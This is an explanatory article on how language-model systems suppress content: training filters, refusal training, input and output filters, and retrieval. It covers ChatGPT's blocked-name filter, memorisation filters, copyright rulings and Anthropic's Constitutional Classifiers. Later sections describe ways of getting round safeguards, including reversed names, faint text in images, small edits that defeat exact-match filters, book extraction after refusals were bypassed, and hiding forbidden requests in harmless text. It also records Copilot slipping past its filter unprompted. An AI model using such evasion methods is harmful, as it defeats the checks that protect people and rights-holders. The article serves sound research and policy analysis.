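# Where content is suppressed in language-model systems: filters, training and search tools

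## The points in a language-model system where content can be removed

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude combines such a model with standing instructions, a search tool, filters and a window to type into. Together these make up a *language-model system*, and content can be removed at several places in it. Developers withhold some content for safety, such as instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous. Other removals protect privacy or copyright, or satisfy a government that wants an event left unmentioned. Largely the same methods serve all these purposes, so users can rarely tell from a refusal why the content was withheld. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, 2025) treats political censorship as a subset of refusals and describes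 the two as inherently hard to tell apart.

Several parties affect what the user reads. The *developer* trains the model. The *operator*, often the same company, runs a product that uses it. People reach the model by different *access routes*: the official app, the interface that other programs use to send it requests (API), another company's servers, or their own computer.

In an invented example, Orla Venstrom, mayor of the town of Hask, resigned in 1998 after the *Hask Courier* reported that she had taken a bribe from a quarry company. A user asks a chatbot why she resigned. If the model has been exposed to the story and nobody has removed anything, the chatbot cites the reported bribe.

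### What training leaves out

Training sets the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine what the model knows and does. *Data filtering* removes documents or passages from the training data so that the model does not learn them. The developer could drop every *Courier* article about the resignation. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tests a finer method, which filters single tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps the rest of each document in the training data.

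When asked about Venstrom, the filtered model may answer that it has no information, or it may make up an answer. Mayors often step down for their health, so "for health reasons" is a likely continuation, and the user gets a confident but false answer, usually called a *hallucination*. The filtering can also fail without anyone noticing. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns that models can piece together harmful abilities from material that looks harmless. In Hask, the model might be able to work out why Venstrom resigned from a court record about the quarry and the date of the resignation.

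*Refusal training* comes after the main training phase and teaches the model to decline or deflect certain requests. The developer shows the model examples of the desired reply, or rewards the replies that human raters prefer. The chatbot might then say that it cannot discuss this person, or give a smoother reply that is harder to notice as a deflection, such as "Venstrom served the town for eleven years and left to pursue other interests."

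*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) argues that refusal training rewrites the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, and rejects the common picture of it as a thin layer that someone could peel off. The Frontier Model Forum describes current safety training as changing surface behaviour and leaving the underlying capabilities alone. The two accounts are compatible because the knowledge is still in the weights, along with a learned habit of not mentioning it.

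*Unlearning* aims to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, but the knowledge may only appear to be gone. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a little further training on a small dataset may bring the "unlearned" material back.

### From the question to the screen

After training, the weights stay fixed, and any further removal happens while the system handles a message. The first check is the *input filter*, a program outside the model that examines the user's message before the model answers it. If the filter blocks the question about Venstrom, the model never receives it, and the user sees an error message or a stock notice that the request cannot go ahead.

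If a question passes, the model reads it after the *system prompt*, which contains the operator's standing instructions. An operator might forbid any talk of officials' resignations, and the chatbot would politely change the subject. If told not to use the *Hask Courier* as a source, the chatbot would answer from whatever other information it had. Such instructions depend entirely on the model's trained tendency to follow them.

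*Retrieval* means fetching documents, usually by web search, for the model to use while it answers. A page can be excluded at this stage without any change to the model. Anthropic, which develops Claude, lets operators restrict a search request to a list of web domains or exclude a list of domains. The newspaper could also block its own pages. OpenAI uses one crawler to collect pages for training and another for ChatGPT's search, and a website owner can block either one through robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers. The *Courier* could therefore stay out of the training data and still appear in search results.

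If the search misses the *Courier* and finds the town hall's website, the chatbot reports, with a citation, that Venstrom left for family reasons. The answer is false, although the model has summarised its source correctly.

Retrieval can also undo a removal. Lin distinguishes what the weights encode, what the current conversation contains (including fetched pages), and what the product stores elsewhere, such as user profiles and document collections. Data filtering removes content only from the weights, so a single search result from the *Courier* makes the bribe available to the model again. The Frontier Model Forum also acknowledges this limitation.

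The *output filter* comes last and checks the answer before or while the user sees it. *BELLS-O* (2026), an evaluation of such filters, describes them as covering cases where the model fails to refuse. Chatbots usually display text as the model writes it, so what the user notices depends on when the filter runs. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two settings for operators. In the default setting, the system holds back each piece of the answer until the filter has scanned it, which causes a delay. In the other, the user sees text immediately while the filter scans it, and the filter can only stop the text that follows. With the second setting, the answer might stop mid-sentence, at "Venstrom resigned in 1998 after the *Courier* reported". Some products also replace the partial answer already on the screen with an apology.

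### How a filter decides

A *keyword filter* blocks text that contains a listed word, name or phrase. It compares strings of characters without interpreting their meaning. In Microsoft's version, the operator marks each entry as an exact match or a regular expression, a pattern that can match several spellings. The filter is fast and always gives the same result for the same text. However, an entry for "Venstrom" also blocks a question about a violinist called Venstrom, and it lets through a question about "the Hask mayor who took the quarry's money" because the name doesn't appear.

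A *classifier* is a model trained on labelled examples to score a text as allowed or not allowed by what it appears to mean. It gives each new text a score, such as 0.83, and the system blocks anything above a chosen threshold. Microsoft sorts violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm into four levels (safe, low, medium, high) and by default blocks medium and high in both users' messages and answers. An operator can also ask a general language model, without special training, whether a text is harmful. This is easy to set up but takes more computing and time per message.

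A classifier could recognise the question about the quarry's money even if the question contained no name, but it makes a different kind of mistake. Yadav and colleagues cite work in which language models used for moderation mistook mentions of an offensive term for uses of it, and so flagged people who were arguing against hateful speech.

*Under-blocking* is letting through content that the filter was meant to stop. *Over-blocking* is stopping content that it was not meant to stop. Take 1,000 invented messages, of which 50 ask about the bribe and 950 about anything else:

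| Filter | Bribe questions blocked | Bribe questions let through (under-blocking) | Other messages blocked (over-blocking) | Other messages let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword "Venstrom" | 30 | 20 | 40 | 910 |
| Classifier, threshold 0.8 | 45 | 5 | 19 | 931 |
| Classifier, threshold 0.5 | 49 | 1 | 95 | 855 |

The keyword filter misses 20 of 50 bribe questions, or 40 per cent, and wrongly blocks 40 of 950 other messages, about 4 per cent. The classifier makes fewer errors of both kinds when its threshold is 0.8. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 catches four more bribe questions but wrongly blocks 76 more harmless messages. Moving a threshold always reduces one kind of error and increases the other, so reducing both requires a better classifier.

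When the forbidden subject is rare, even a classifier with a low error rate can block far more harmless messages than forbidden ones. If the classifier at 0.8 screens a million messages, of which 100 concern the bribe, it still catches 90 of them. But it also wrongly blocks 2 per cent of the nearly one million harmless messages. That is about 20,000 wrong refusals, or more than 200 for every correct block.

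### Absent, suppressed or blocked

Knowledge is *absent* when it is in neither the model's weights nor the pages the model has been given. It is *suppressed* when the model can be shown to have it but does not state it when asked normally. Suppose the chatbot declines the direct question about Venstrom but names her when someone asks for a history of bribery in quarrying, which shows that it had the fact. An answer is *blocked* when the model has produced it and an output filter then stops it. An input filter acts before the model can answer, so the result does not show whether the model had the knowledge. On the puzzle benchmark *EnigmaForge* (2026), for example, a content filter stopped 585 of 600 attempts by Claude Fable 5.1, which scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 puzzles it answered.

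These conditions look alike to the user. If a chatbot replies "I have no information about that", the *Courier* may have been filtered out of its training data. Refusal training may have taught it to claim ignorance, or the system prompt may require the phrase. The search may have returned nothing, or an output filter may have replaced a full answer with a stock sentence. It may also be that nobody suppressed anything and the training data contained little about the mayor of a small town.

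Researchers' categories can also obscure why a system gave no answer. Yadav and colleagues count "I don't know" as a complete refusal, which groups cases where a model lacks the answer with cases where it withholds it. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) audited whether models follow their own stated safety rules. During the audit, the filter on Microsoft's Azure service blocked one prompt for OpenAI's o4-mini. The audit recorded this as a refusal but also kept a flag showing that the provider's filter was responsible.

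Developers can see more about where content was blocked than people using an app can. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three signals that a program can receive through the developer interface. When a classifier cuts an answer short, the response carries a "refusal" marker and can name the policy category. A failed input check returns an error code. When the model itself declines, the refusal arrives as ordinary text. Someone using an app sees only what the operator chooses to display, and may see no sign of a block, because Anthropic advises operators to send refused requests to another of its models instead of showing the user a refusal. For models whose weights are private, Lin considers the boundary between trained behaviour and outside filters "empirically opaque".

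It is easier to find where content is removed with an *open-weight model*, because its developer has published the weights and anyone can run it without the developer's filters. If the answer about Venstrom appears on a private computer but not in the official app, something outside the model is probably suppressing it.

### Who can change each point, and how fast

Mistakes in filtering the training data take the longest to fix. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers may discover bad filtering only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to retrain the model from scratch. Filtering only during the last part of training is faster, but it worked far worse than filtering throughout in the experiments of *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*.

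By contrast, an operator on Microsoft's platform can assign a different filter to a running model with immediate effect, or choose one for a single request. However, Microsoft allows only approved customers to delete certain controls. More parties can remove content from retrieval than from any other part of the system, because the operator, the search provider and the website owner can each remove a page without asking the others.

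| Point | Who can change it | When the change takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Developer | When a newly trained model replaces the old one |
| Refusal training, unlearning | Developer; for an open-weight model, anyone able to train it further | After another round of training |
| System prompt | Operator | From the next request that uses the new prompt |
| Retrieval: permitted domains | Operator | From the next request |
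| Retrieval: search index and ranking | Search provider | When the provider updates them |
| Retrieval: crawler access | Website owner | About 24 hours for OpenAI's search |
| Input and output filters | Operator, within the platform's limits | At once on Microsoft's platform |

A change also affects only the people who use the access route where it is made. A new output filter in the official app does not affect a user who runs the same model at home. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that nobody can recall model weights once they are published, so a developer's later corrections do not change the copies that people have already downloaded.

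## The names ChatGPT would not say, 2023 to 2025

From 2023 until at least April 2025, ChatGPT stopped mid-answer whenever its answer included one of a few people's names. Most of these people had publicly objected to something false that ChatGPT had written about them, or had asked OpenAI to delete their data. OpenAI has explained very little of this, so the evidence comes mainly from reporters and users who typed in the names and recorded what happened.

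### From Brian Hood to Ted Rall

In April 2023 Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery in a case where he had been the whistleblower. According to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024), Hood set a 28-day deadline, and OpenAI settled the matter in time by agreeing to filter out the false statements. Binns and Edwards (2024), however, write in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* that Hood sued and apparently dropped the suit in February 2024. By mid-2023, reporters at Ars Technica had noticed that ChatGPT failed whenever Hood's name came up.

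That same spring, the privacy advocate Alexander Hanff found that ChatGPT's answers described him as dead. He asked OpenAI to erase his data. By his account, the company filtered his name instead. He replied that filtering his name did not erase his data and demanded, apparently without success, that OpenAI delete GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Jonathan Turley, a law professor at George Washington University, learned in April 2023 that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment claim against him. As he recounts in *Ghosted by ChatGPT* (2024), it placed the incident on a 2018 trip to Alaska with law students while he was teaching at Georgetown. The trip never took place, and Turley has never taught at Georgetown. ChatGPT also cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. Turley did not sue, and OpenAI never contacted him. For more than a year, he writes, people who asked ChatGPT about him got an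 error message.

The errors attracted little attention until late November 2024, when users discovered that the name "David Mayer" ended a chat. 404 Media, in *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, reported the same error for Turley and for Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor who studies internet governance. Other users added David Faber, a presenter on the business channel CNBC, and Guido Scorza, an Italian data protection lawyer. By 3 December, "David Mayer" worked again. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that five other names still produced the error.

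The evidence for 2025 comes from the American political cartoonist Ted Rall. He described getting the same error for his own name in *I Have Been Un-personed by ChatGPT* (February 2025) and again in *ChatGPT Is Disappearing Its Enemies* (April 2025). In 2023, he had complained in the Wall Street Journal that ChatGPT had libelled him. It is unclear whether ChatGPT still stops at any of these names in 2026.

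| Name | Possible reason for the block | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander Hanff | Asked OpenAI to erase his data | Blocked in 2023, by his own account |
| Brian Hood | Threatened to sue over a false bribery claim | Blocked, December 2024 |
| Jonathan Turley | Wrote about a false harassment claim | Blocked, December 2024 |
| Guido Scorza | Posted about a request to delete his data | Blocked, December 2024 |
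| Jonathan Zittrain | None known; he made no request | Blocked, December 2024 |
| David Faber | None known | Blocked, December 2024 |
| David Mayer | OpenAI called it a mistake | Working again by 3 December 2024 |
| Ted Rall | Wrote about being libelled | Blocked, April 2025 |

### What OpenAI confirmed and what reporters inferred

The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) reports two statements from OpenAI. The first was that ChatGPT may sometimes withhold information about people to protect their privacy. The second was that one of the company's tools had "mistakenly flagged" Mayer's name and kept it out of responses. In The New York Times's *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*, an OpenAI spokesman declined to comment on individual cases. The company has not published a list of blocked names or the reasons for including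 them.

The link to defamation is an inference. Ars Technica argued that the filter probably dated from Hood's settlement and that the other names were added because of similar complaints. Techdirt, in *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names*, objected that this was the same speculation everyone else had offered. Benj Edwards, who wrote the Ars Technica article, replied in the comments that OpenAI read his articles and had not disputed them.

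A company's silence is only weak evidence that an explanation is right, and this pattern has exceptions. Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, sued OpenAI for defamation, but ChatGPT wrote his name without trouble. It would not write Zittrain's name, though he had not complained or asked for anything. Reporters also noticed that the New York Times cites work by both Turley and Zittrain in its copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, but the names of other authors cited there caused no error.

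It was unclear whom the block on "David Mayer" was meant to protect. Many users suspected a request from David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of the banking family, but he told the Guardian that he had made none. Others pointed to David Mayer, a theatre historian in Manchester who had died in 2023. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI added names piecemeal, some after legal threats and some after privacy requests, and that its tool flagged "David Mayer" in the process. This would explain the blocks on Hood, Turley and Scorza reasonably well, but not those on Zittrain or Faber.

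### Evidence that the block was outside the model

The Wall Street Journal reported that when users asked ChatGPT who David Mayer was, it started to answer, stopped partway, deleted the text on the screen and displayed "I'm unable to produce a response." The chat then ended. A trained refusal would have left the chat open. Something other than the model removed the answer while the model was producing it. Some Chinese chat services delete answers in a similar way.

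Two tests show that the name did not have to be in the user's message. 404 Media reported that a request to read "reyam divad" from right to left caused the error. Rall asked whether there were any left-wing political cartoonists named Ted. By his account, ChatGPT answered "Yes, there are left-wing cartoonists," and then the error appeared. An input filter looking for "David Mayer" or "Ted Rall" would have let both messages through, so the trigger was probably the name in the answer. Typing a blocked name into a prompt also ended the chat. OpenAI may have had a second check on users' messages, or the model may have tended to repeat the name in its reply.

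The best evidence that a filter outside the model blocked the names comes from Ars Technica, which found that they had no effect on answers through OpenAI's developer interface or its Playground, a website where developers test models. Anything in the model's weights should have affected those routes too. So should a *glitch token*, a rare string that makes a model behave erratically, which is what some users thought "David Mayer" was. A company that builds its own chatbot on OpenAI's models presumably gets the model without the name filter, and with it any false story the filter was blocking.

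OpenAI restored the name "David Mayer" about a week after users began discussing the block. A fix that quick is also more consistent with a change to a list of blocked names than with a change to the model's weights.

ChatGPT's own explanations are no use as evidence. When the New York Times asked ChatGPT why it had been unable to write Mayer's name, it replied that it could normally mention any name. It gave the Independent a different answer, citing "privacy concerns, data biases, and incomplete datasets". A model does not automatically receive a record of what an outside filter has done to its answers, but it will still produce a plausible explanation if asked.

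### Why matching a name fails in both directions

A name is a poor way to identify a person because other people may share it. Long before ChatGPT existed, the theatre historian David Mayer was mistaken for a Chechen rebel on a terror watch list who had used "David Mayer" as an alias. Mayer's family told the New York Times that his travel plans were thwarted, his payments frozen and his academic correspondence blocked, and that the trouble lasted until he died at 94. ChatGPT's filter made the same kind of error on a larger scale, since it blocked the name no matter which David Mayer was meant. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a pupil with that name.

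Shared names can also cause false claims. Binns and Edwards cite an American libel case in which a chatbot attributed the acts of a convicted terrorist to a technology expert with the same name, Jeffrey Battle. A keyword filter on "Jeffrey Battle" cannot distinguish between the two men, so it would protect the expert from the accusation but would also remove his real career and accurate information about the terrorist. Reuben Binns told the Wall Street Journal that data protection needs some way to make shared names unique.

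The filter also stops ChatGPT from summarizing a web page if the summary repeats a blocked name from the page. Ars Technica expected this to happen with its own article about the filter, and noted that a website owner could deliberately add a blocked name to a page to keep ChatGPT from processing it. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, put "David Mayer" in an image of a mathematical equation, in lettering so faint that it was almost invisible. ChatGPT stopped when it processed the image, and a user who missed the lettering would not have known why.

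Yet the filter also misses things. While "David Mayer" was blocked, ChatGPT answered questions about "David de Rothschild" normally, although his full name contains the blocked phrase. So anyone known by a second form of their name may still be reachable. (Experiments on exact matching, which the next section covers, test the weakness more systematically.)

Descriptions like "the Hask mayor" in the earlier example can also get past a name filter. ChatGPT could repeat the invented Alaska story and identify Turley only by his university and his television work. Binns and Edwards explain that a developer cannot simply test for such cases in advance, because a language model accepts any text, a small change in wording can change the answer, and the model picks its words partly at random. In a conventional database, by contrast, someone can check every possible query and see which ones return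 the offending record. The published tests concentrated on names, so it is unknown how often ChatGPT repeated the stories about Hood and Turley using descriptions instead.

Rall tried the reverse, looking for true facts about himself. ChatGPT named Jeff MacNelly as the winner of a 1995 journalism award that Rall had won, and Janet Tashjian, who writes for children and young adults, as the author of Rall's best-known book. It also left Rall out of the finalists for the 1996 Pulitzer Prize in cartooning, but it got two of the three names wrong, and one of those errors had nothing to do with the filter. The answers may just be ordinary hallucinations, although Rall took them as a sign of how determined ChatGPT was not to admit that he existed. An output filter can stop a correct answer, but it does not by itself make the model substitute another name. To tell which explanation was right, Rall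 would have needed to ask the same questions through the developer interface, or ask ChatGPT about prizes won by cartoonists whose names it could write.

### Blocking, correcting and erasing under European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data accurate and gives people the right to have false data about them corrected or erased. In April 2024, noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, used these rules to complain to the Austrian regulator that ChatGPT kept getting a person's date of birth wrong. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) described the complainant only as a public figure, but Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant.

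According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date. It said it could block answers to prompts containing Schrems's name, but only by blocking everything else about him. This is the closest thing to an official explanation of why one false statement about Hood or Turley might lead to a block on the whole name. A conventional database stores a date of birth in a field that someone can correct, but a language model generates the date from weights that also produce many other outputs. A simple filter on the output cannot determine whose birthday a date is.

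The second complaint concerned a much more serious falsehood. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story was invented, but the answer was right that Holmen has three sons and that his home town is Trondheim. In March 2025, noyb (2025) asked the Norwegian regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and to *fine-tune* the model (train it a little further) so that its answers about Holmen became accurate. noyb also asked for a temporary limit on the use of his data and suggested a fine.

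By then ChatGPT had stopped telling the story, without OpenAI needing to block Holmen's name. ChatGPT now searched the web when someone asked who a person was. OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that the complaint was about an earlier version and that search had improved accuracy. For Holmen this was clearly better than a name filter, because people can still ask about him and about anyone who shares his name. But it works only if the system runs a search and the web pages are right. In *AI hallucinations* (2025), noyb accepts that the murder story had gone but objects that the false data may still be in the model. It argues that the GDPR covers data a company processes internally just as much as data it shows to users.

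That objection assumes that a model contains personal data at all. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in a 2024 discussion paper that it does not. On this view, a model holds fragments of words and statistical patterns, and turns them into statements about a person only when it answers. If that is right, the law applies to the answer, and blocking the answer could be enough. Binns and Edwards reject this argument, pointing out that encrypted text is also unreadable to humans but still counts as personal data, and that researchers have traced particular facts to particular computations inside a model. They concede that Hamburg may be right about people with no online presence. That could matter for Holmen, since the model may never have learned the false claim that he was a murderer and may have produced a likely-sounding story about an unfamiliar Norwegian name. However, the correct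 details about his family are hard to explain by chance alone.

If the law does reach into the weights, a developer has several options, all of them less certain or more expensive than a filter:

- **Retraining without the person's data** is effective but costly. It would also do little for Holmen if the false story was never in the data.
- **Unlearning** costs less but tends to make the model worse at other things. Binns and Edwards expect a significant loss of performance if requests reach the hundreds of thousands, although they extrapolate from tests on documents, not people. For comparison, Google handled about three million requests to remove search results in the first five years of Europe's "right to be forgotten".
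- **Knowledge editing** changes the weights in certain layers of the model to replace one fact with another. In the experiments that Binns and Edwards describe, the new fact also appeared when the question was worded differently. This comes closest to what Schrems asked for, but edits can damage performance elsewhere, and it was unclear in 2024 whether the method would scale to everyone who might ask.

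Regulators have not decided whether blocking a name is enough. In September 2024, Austria's regulator concluded that it was not solely responsible for the Schrems complaint, and the case passed to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European base. The case was still pending in late 2025, according to noyb's log of the proceedings, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. Ireland also took the lead on the Holmen complaint, which noyb still listed as pending in early 2026.

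Italy's regulator went further than the others and fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, though for different failings, such as training ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis and having no age checks. A court in Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) notes that the fine had been Europe's only final decision about the period of ChatGPT's launch. The court had not yet published its reasons, and the regulator could still appeal.

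### Whether a blunt filter is a reasonable remedy

The main argument for the filter is speed. A false accusation can do harm every time someone reads it, and Binns and Edwards suggest that a libel victim is likely to care more about stopping it than about winning damages. Someone whom ChatGPT falsely describes as a child murderer may well prefer that it produce nothing about them. OpenAI can add a name to a list within Hood's 28 days, whereas Binns and Edwards count an average of 33 months between new versions of GPT. The filter is also dependable within its narrow limits, because it catches the exact name every time.

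Techdirt regards the filter as the cheapest way to end legal threats but doubts that it can last. It would place responsibility on users who publish a chatbot's claims without checking them. That works for a journalist who prints a false story, but it is less convincing for an employer who asks ChatGPT about a job applicant, believes the answer and never publishes anything. At the other extreme, noyb argues that a system that cannot produce accurate information about individuals should not produce any information about them. Applied strictly, that rule would remove many useful and correct answers about public figures.

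More fundamentally, the filter can harm the people it is supposed to protect. Rall worries that readers who use ChatGPT to look for cartoonists will not find him. Turley objects that OpenAI removed the person instead of the error, and asks whether people should have a right to be known as well as a right to be forgotten. American law has no established precedent for a right to be known.

OpenAI could easily fix some of this by asking people before blocking their names, telling users when a privacy block has stopped an answer, and lifting the block once search or a newer model has dealt with the false claim. Hood might reasonably agree to those terms, but while the block lasted it would still affect everyone who shares his name, and nobody would have asked them.

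## Output filters under test: exact matching, trained classifiers and proven limits

ChatGPT's name filter apparently used a short list. Exact matching can also use a very long one, such as every phrase that a model is likely to have *memorised*, meaning it can reproduce the phrase word for word from its training data. Memorisation is a problem when the text is a private address or a copyrighted novel. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a filter that blocks every listed phrase and measured how much memorised text still got through.

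### A filter for copied phrases

The simplest way to stop copying is to wait for the whole answer, compare it with the training data and discard it if it matches. But an answer that copies a passage and then drifts away from it would pass. And when a model is very confident of a memorised passage, it may produce the same rejected answer every time it tries again. The filter that Ippolito and colleagues built, called MemFree, therefore checks each token as the model produces it:

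1. Before the model goes into use, the developer cuts the training data into overlapping phrases of ten tokens and keeps those that occur repeatedly, because models mostly memorise text they have met many times.
2. The developer enters these phrases in a compact index called a *Bloom filter*. This is a long row of zeros. A set of formulas turns each phrase into several positions in the row, and the developer changes the zeros there to ones.
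3. When the model proposes a token, the program joins it to the nine tokens before it and works out the positions for that phrase. If any position still holds a zero, the phrase is not in the index and the token stands.
4. If all the positions hold ones, the program sets the token's probability to zero and the model picks a different one.

The index never misses a listed phrase, but it occasionally blocks an unlisted one whose positions all happen to hold ones. For the Pile, a public training set of about 800 gigabytes, the index took up only 1.6 gigabytes, or 40.5 if it also included phrases that occur only once. The phrase length of ten tokens is a compromise, since a shorter length would block many everyday expressions and a longer one would let more copying through.

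Ippolito and colleagues tested MemFree on GPT-Neo, a family of models trained on the Pile. They gave each model 50 tokens from the training data and compared the next 50 it generated with the real continuation. The filter made the continuations less similar to the originals at every model size, but some were still obvious copies. Changing one token in every ten is enough to get past the filter. A model's second choice of token is often a trivial variant of its first, such as a misspelling or "&" for "and", so forbidding the first choice can produce a near-copy. In 0.16 per cent of cases, the text was noticeably closer to the original with the filter than without it.

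The same problem affects counts of memorised passages. With no filter in place, Ippolito and colleagues found up to twice as many when they counted close matches as well as exact ones. They warn that their cut-off for a close match was rough and could err either way.

GitHub's Copilot, a commercial product that suggests code to programmers, already had a similar filter. When users switched it on, the filter withheld suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code, though GitHub had not published the exact method. The researchers tested it with a well-known function from the video game Quake. When they asked for the function directly, Copilot stopped before completing it. When the surrounding code was in a different style, Copilot wrote the same function in that style with the variables renamed, and the filter did not block it.

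Copilot sometimes got past the filter without any such prompting. Given the start of a widely copied text, it changed some capitals, made small mistakes or altered the spacing, and the filter no longer detected the match. According to GitHub's documentation, the filter ignored spacing, so the researchers guessed that Copilot had replaced tabs with spaces. They sent their findings to GitHub and OpenAI before publication. The results describe Copilot only as it was in 2022.

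### Why rephrasing defeats a list

The same meaning can be worded in a huge number of ways. Suppose a filter blocks the sentence "Mayor Venstrom took money from the quarry company", and five of its words or phrases could each be written in four equivalent ways. The sentence then has 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 versions, and the filter blocks one of them. The operator could list a shorter piece, such as "took money", but that would also block innocent sentences. Translation and indirect description add many more versions, and language models are very good at producing both.

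Exact matching works best when the string itself needs protecting, as with a password or an account number, but a model can still get past the filter by writing the digits out as words.

More recent studies of memorised text allow for small differences. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) examined memorised novels in Llama 2, an older family of open-weight models from Meta. For one passage, it estimated a probability of zero for an exact copy and 0.86 for a copy within five small edits. A test for exact copies would have counted the passage as not memorised. Larger models were generally more likely to copy.

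Commercial systems have further safeguards, but these did not reliably stop copying either. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025. They supplied a short opening from each book and no other text from it. To measure the result, they counted only nearly identical passages of at least 100 words, and divided the number of matching words by the length of the book. For the first Harry Potter novel, the best runs gave these results:

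| System | Share of the novel recovered | Did the researchers have to get around a refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. These are the most striking results, but most experiments with copyrighted books recovered 10 per cent or less. The settings also differed between systems, so the figures can't be used to rank them. Ahmed and colleagues told the companies their findings and waited 90 days before publishing. At the end of that period, the method still worked on some of the systems.

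### GEMA v OpenAI: are the lyrics in the weights?

Even a perfect output filter would leave memorised text in the weights. In November 2025, a Munich court decided that keeping such text there can itself infringe copyright. GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. According to a law firm's case summary, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court was convinced that GPT-4 and GPT-4o "reproducibly contained" the lyrics.

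The judges inferred this from ChatGPT's answers. PwC's *LG München* explains that they compared the answers with the lyrics in the training data and ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex. They concluded that the model's parameters embodied the lyrics and that this counted as making a copy. Hamburg's data protection commissioner had argued nearly the opposite about personal data, saying that a model holds only fragments and patterns. The two positions concern different laws, but it is hard to see why a model could contain a song but not a fact about a person.

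The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the ruling in GEMA v OpenAI requires OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics both in its models and in their outputs, or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. A filter could help only with the outputs. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* notes that the court knew how hard it is to remove training data from a finished model, but still held the provider responsible for preventing further infringements. The law firm suggests that compliance may require a mixture of filters, licences and retraining. Of these, only a licence would make it lawful to leave the weights as they are.

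How someone gets the text out may also affect who is liable. According to a headnote to the judgment in Bavaria's official legal database (Gesetze Bayern, 2025), responsibility can pass to a user who provokes an output, but not when the prompts are simple. On that reasoning, a company would have a weaker defence if its chatbot recited a novel on request than if a researcher first had to defeat its safeguards.

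OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026). The appeal was still pending on 31 July 2026, when the same court ruled largely in GEMA's favour against the AI music company Suno. *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the German music site laut.de, notes that the Suno ruling was not final either. Among other things, the LG München I (2026) judgment forbids Suno to copy the songs in the United States for training.

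In the Suno case, the court also addressed the objection that a model holds no exact copy. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court compared the model to a JPEG image or an MP3 file, which discards some detail but still contains the work. The article says this contradicts a British court's ruling in the picture agency Getty's case against Stability AI. The EU's Court of Justice may settle part of the question for member states. The European Audiovisual Observatory says the Munich court pointed to a case from Hungary, C-250/25, that was pending before the EU court.

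### Filters that judge meaning

Anthropic built the most thoroughly documented classifiers, a series intended to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They mainly target *universal jailbreaks*, which are ways of asking that get around a system's safeguards for most forbidden questions in a field. Someone without scientific training would need reliable answers to many questions to make such a weapon, so a jailbreak that works once is much less dangerous.

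Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the filter should block and allow. It allows explanations of school chemistry, for example, but not of how to acquire restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training wrote many questions and answers in both categories. The researchers then translated and reworded these, added known jailbreak techniques and mixed in ordinary harmless requests. They used the result to train one classifier for the user's message and another for Claude's answer. After every token of the answer, the output classifier estimates how likely the *whole* answer is to be harmful.

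Sharma and colleagues tested two versions, whose results are easily confused. The first, a prototype, refused far too many requests to be practical. They invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get it to answer ten forbidden questions. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got it to answer all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

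The second version was meant for everyday use, and the researchers reported automated tests of it instead of a similar contest. It refused over 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts of kinds kept out of its training, compared with 14 per cent for Claude alone. It also increased the refusal rate for ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7 per cent more computing.

The contest also exposed a programming error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Testing the classifier by itself would not have revealed the error.

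### A cheaper filter that reads both sides

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described two weaknesses in the older design. Attackers could scatter a forbidden request through a longer harmless text so that the input classifier missed it. They could also get an answer in substitute terms, which seemed harmless when a classifier checked the answer without the question.

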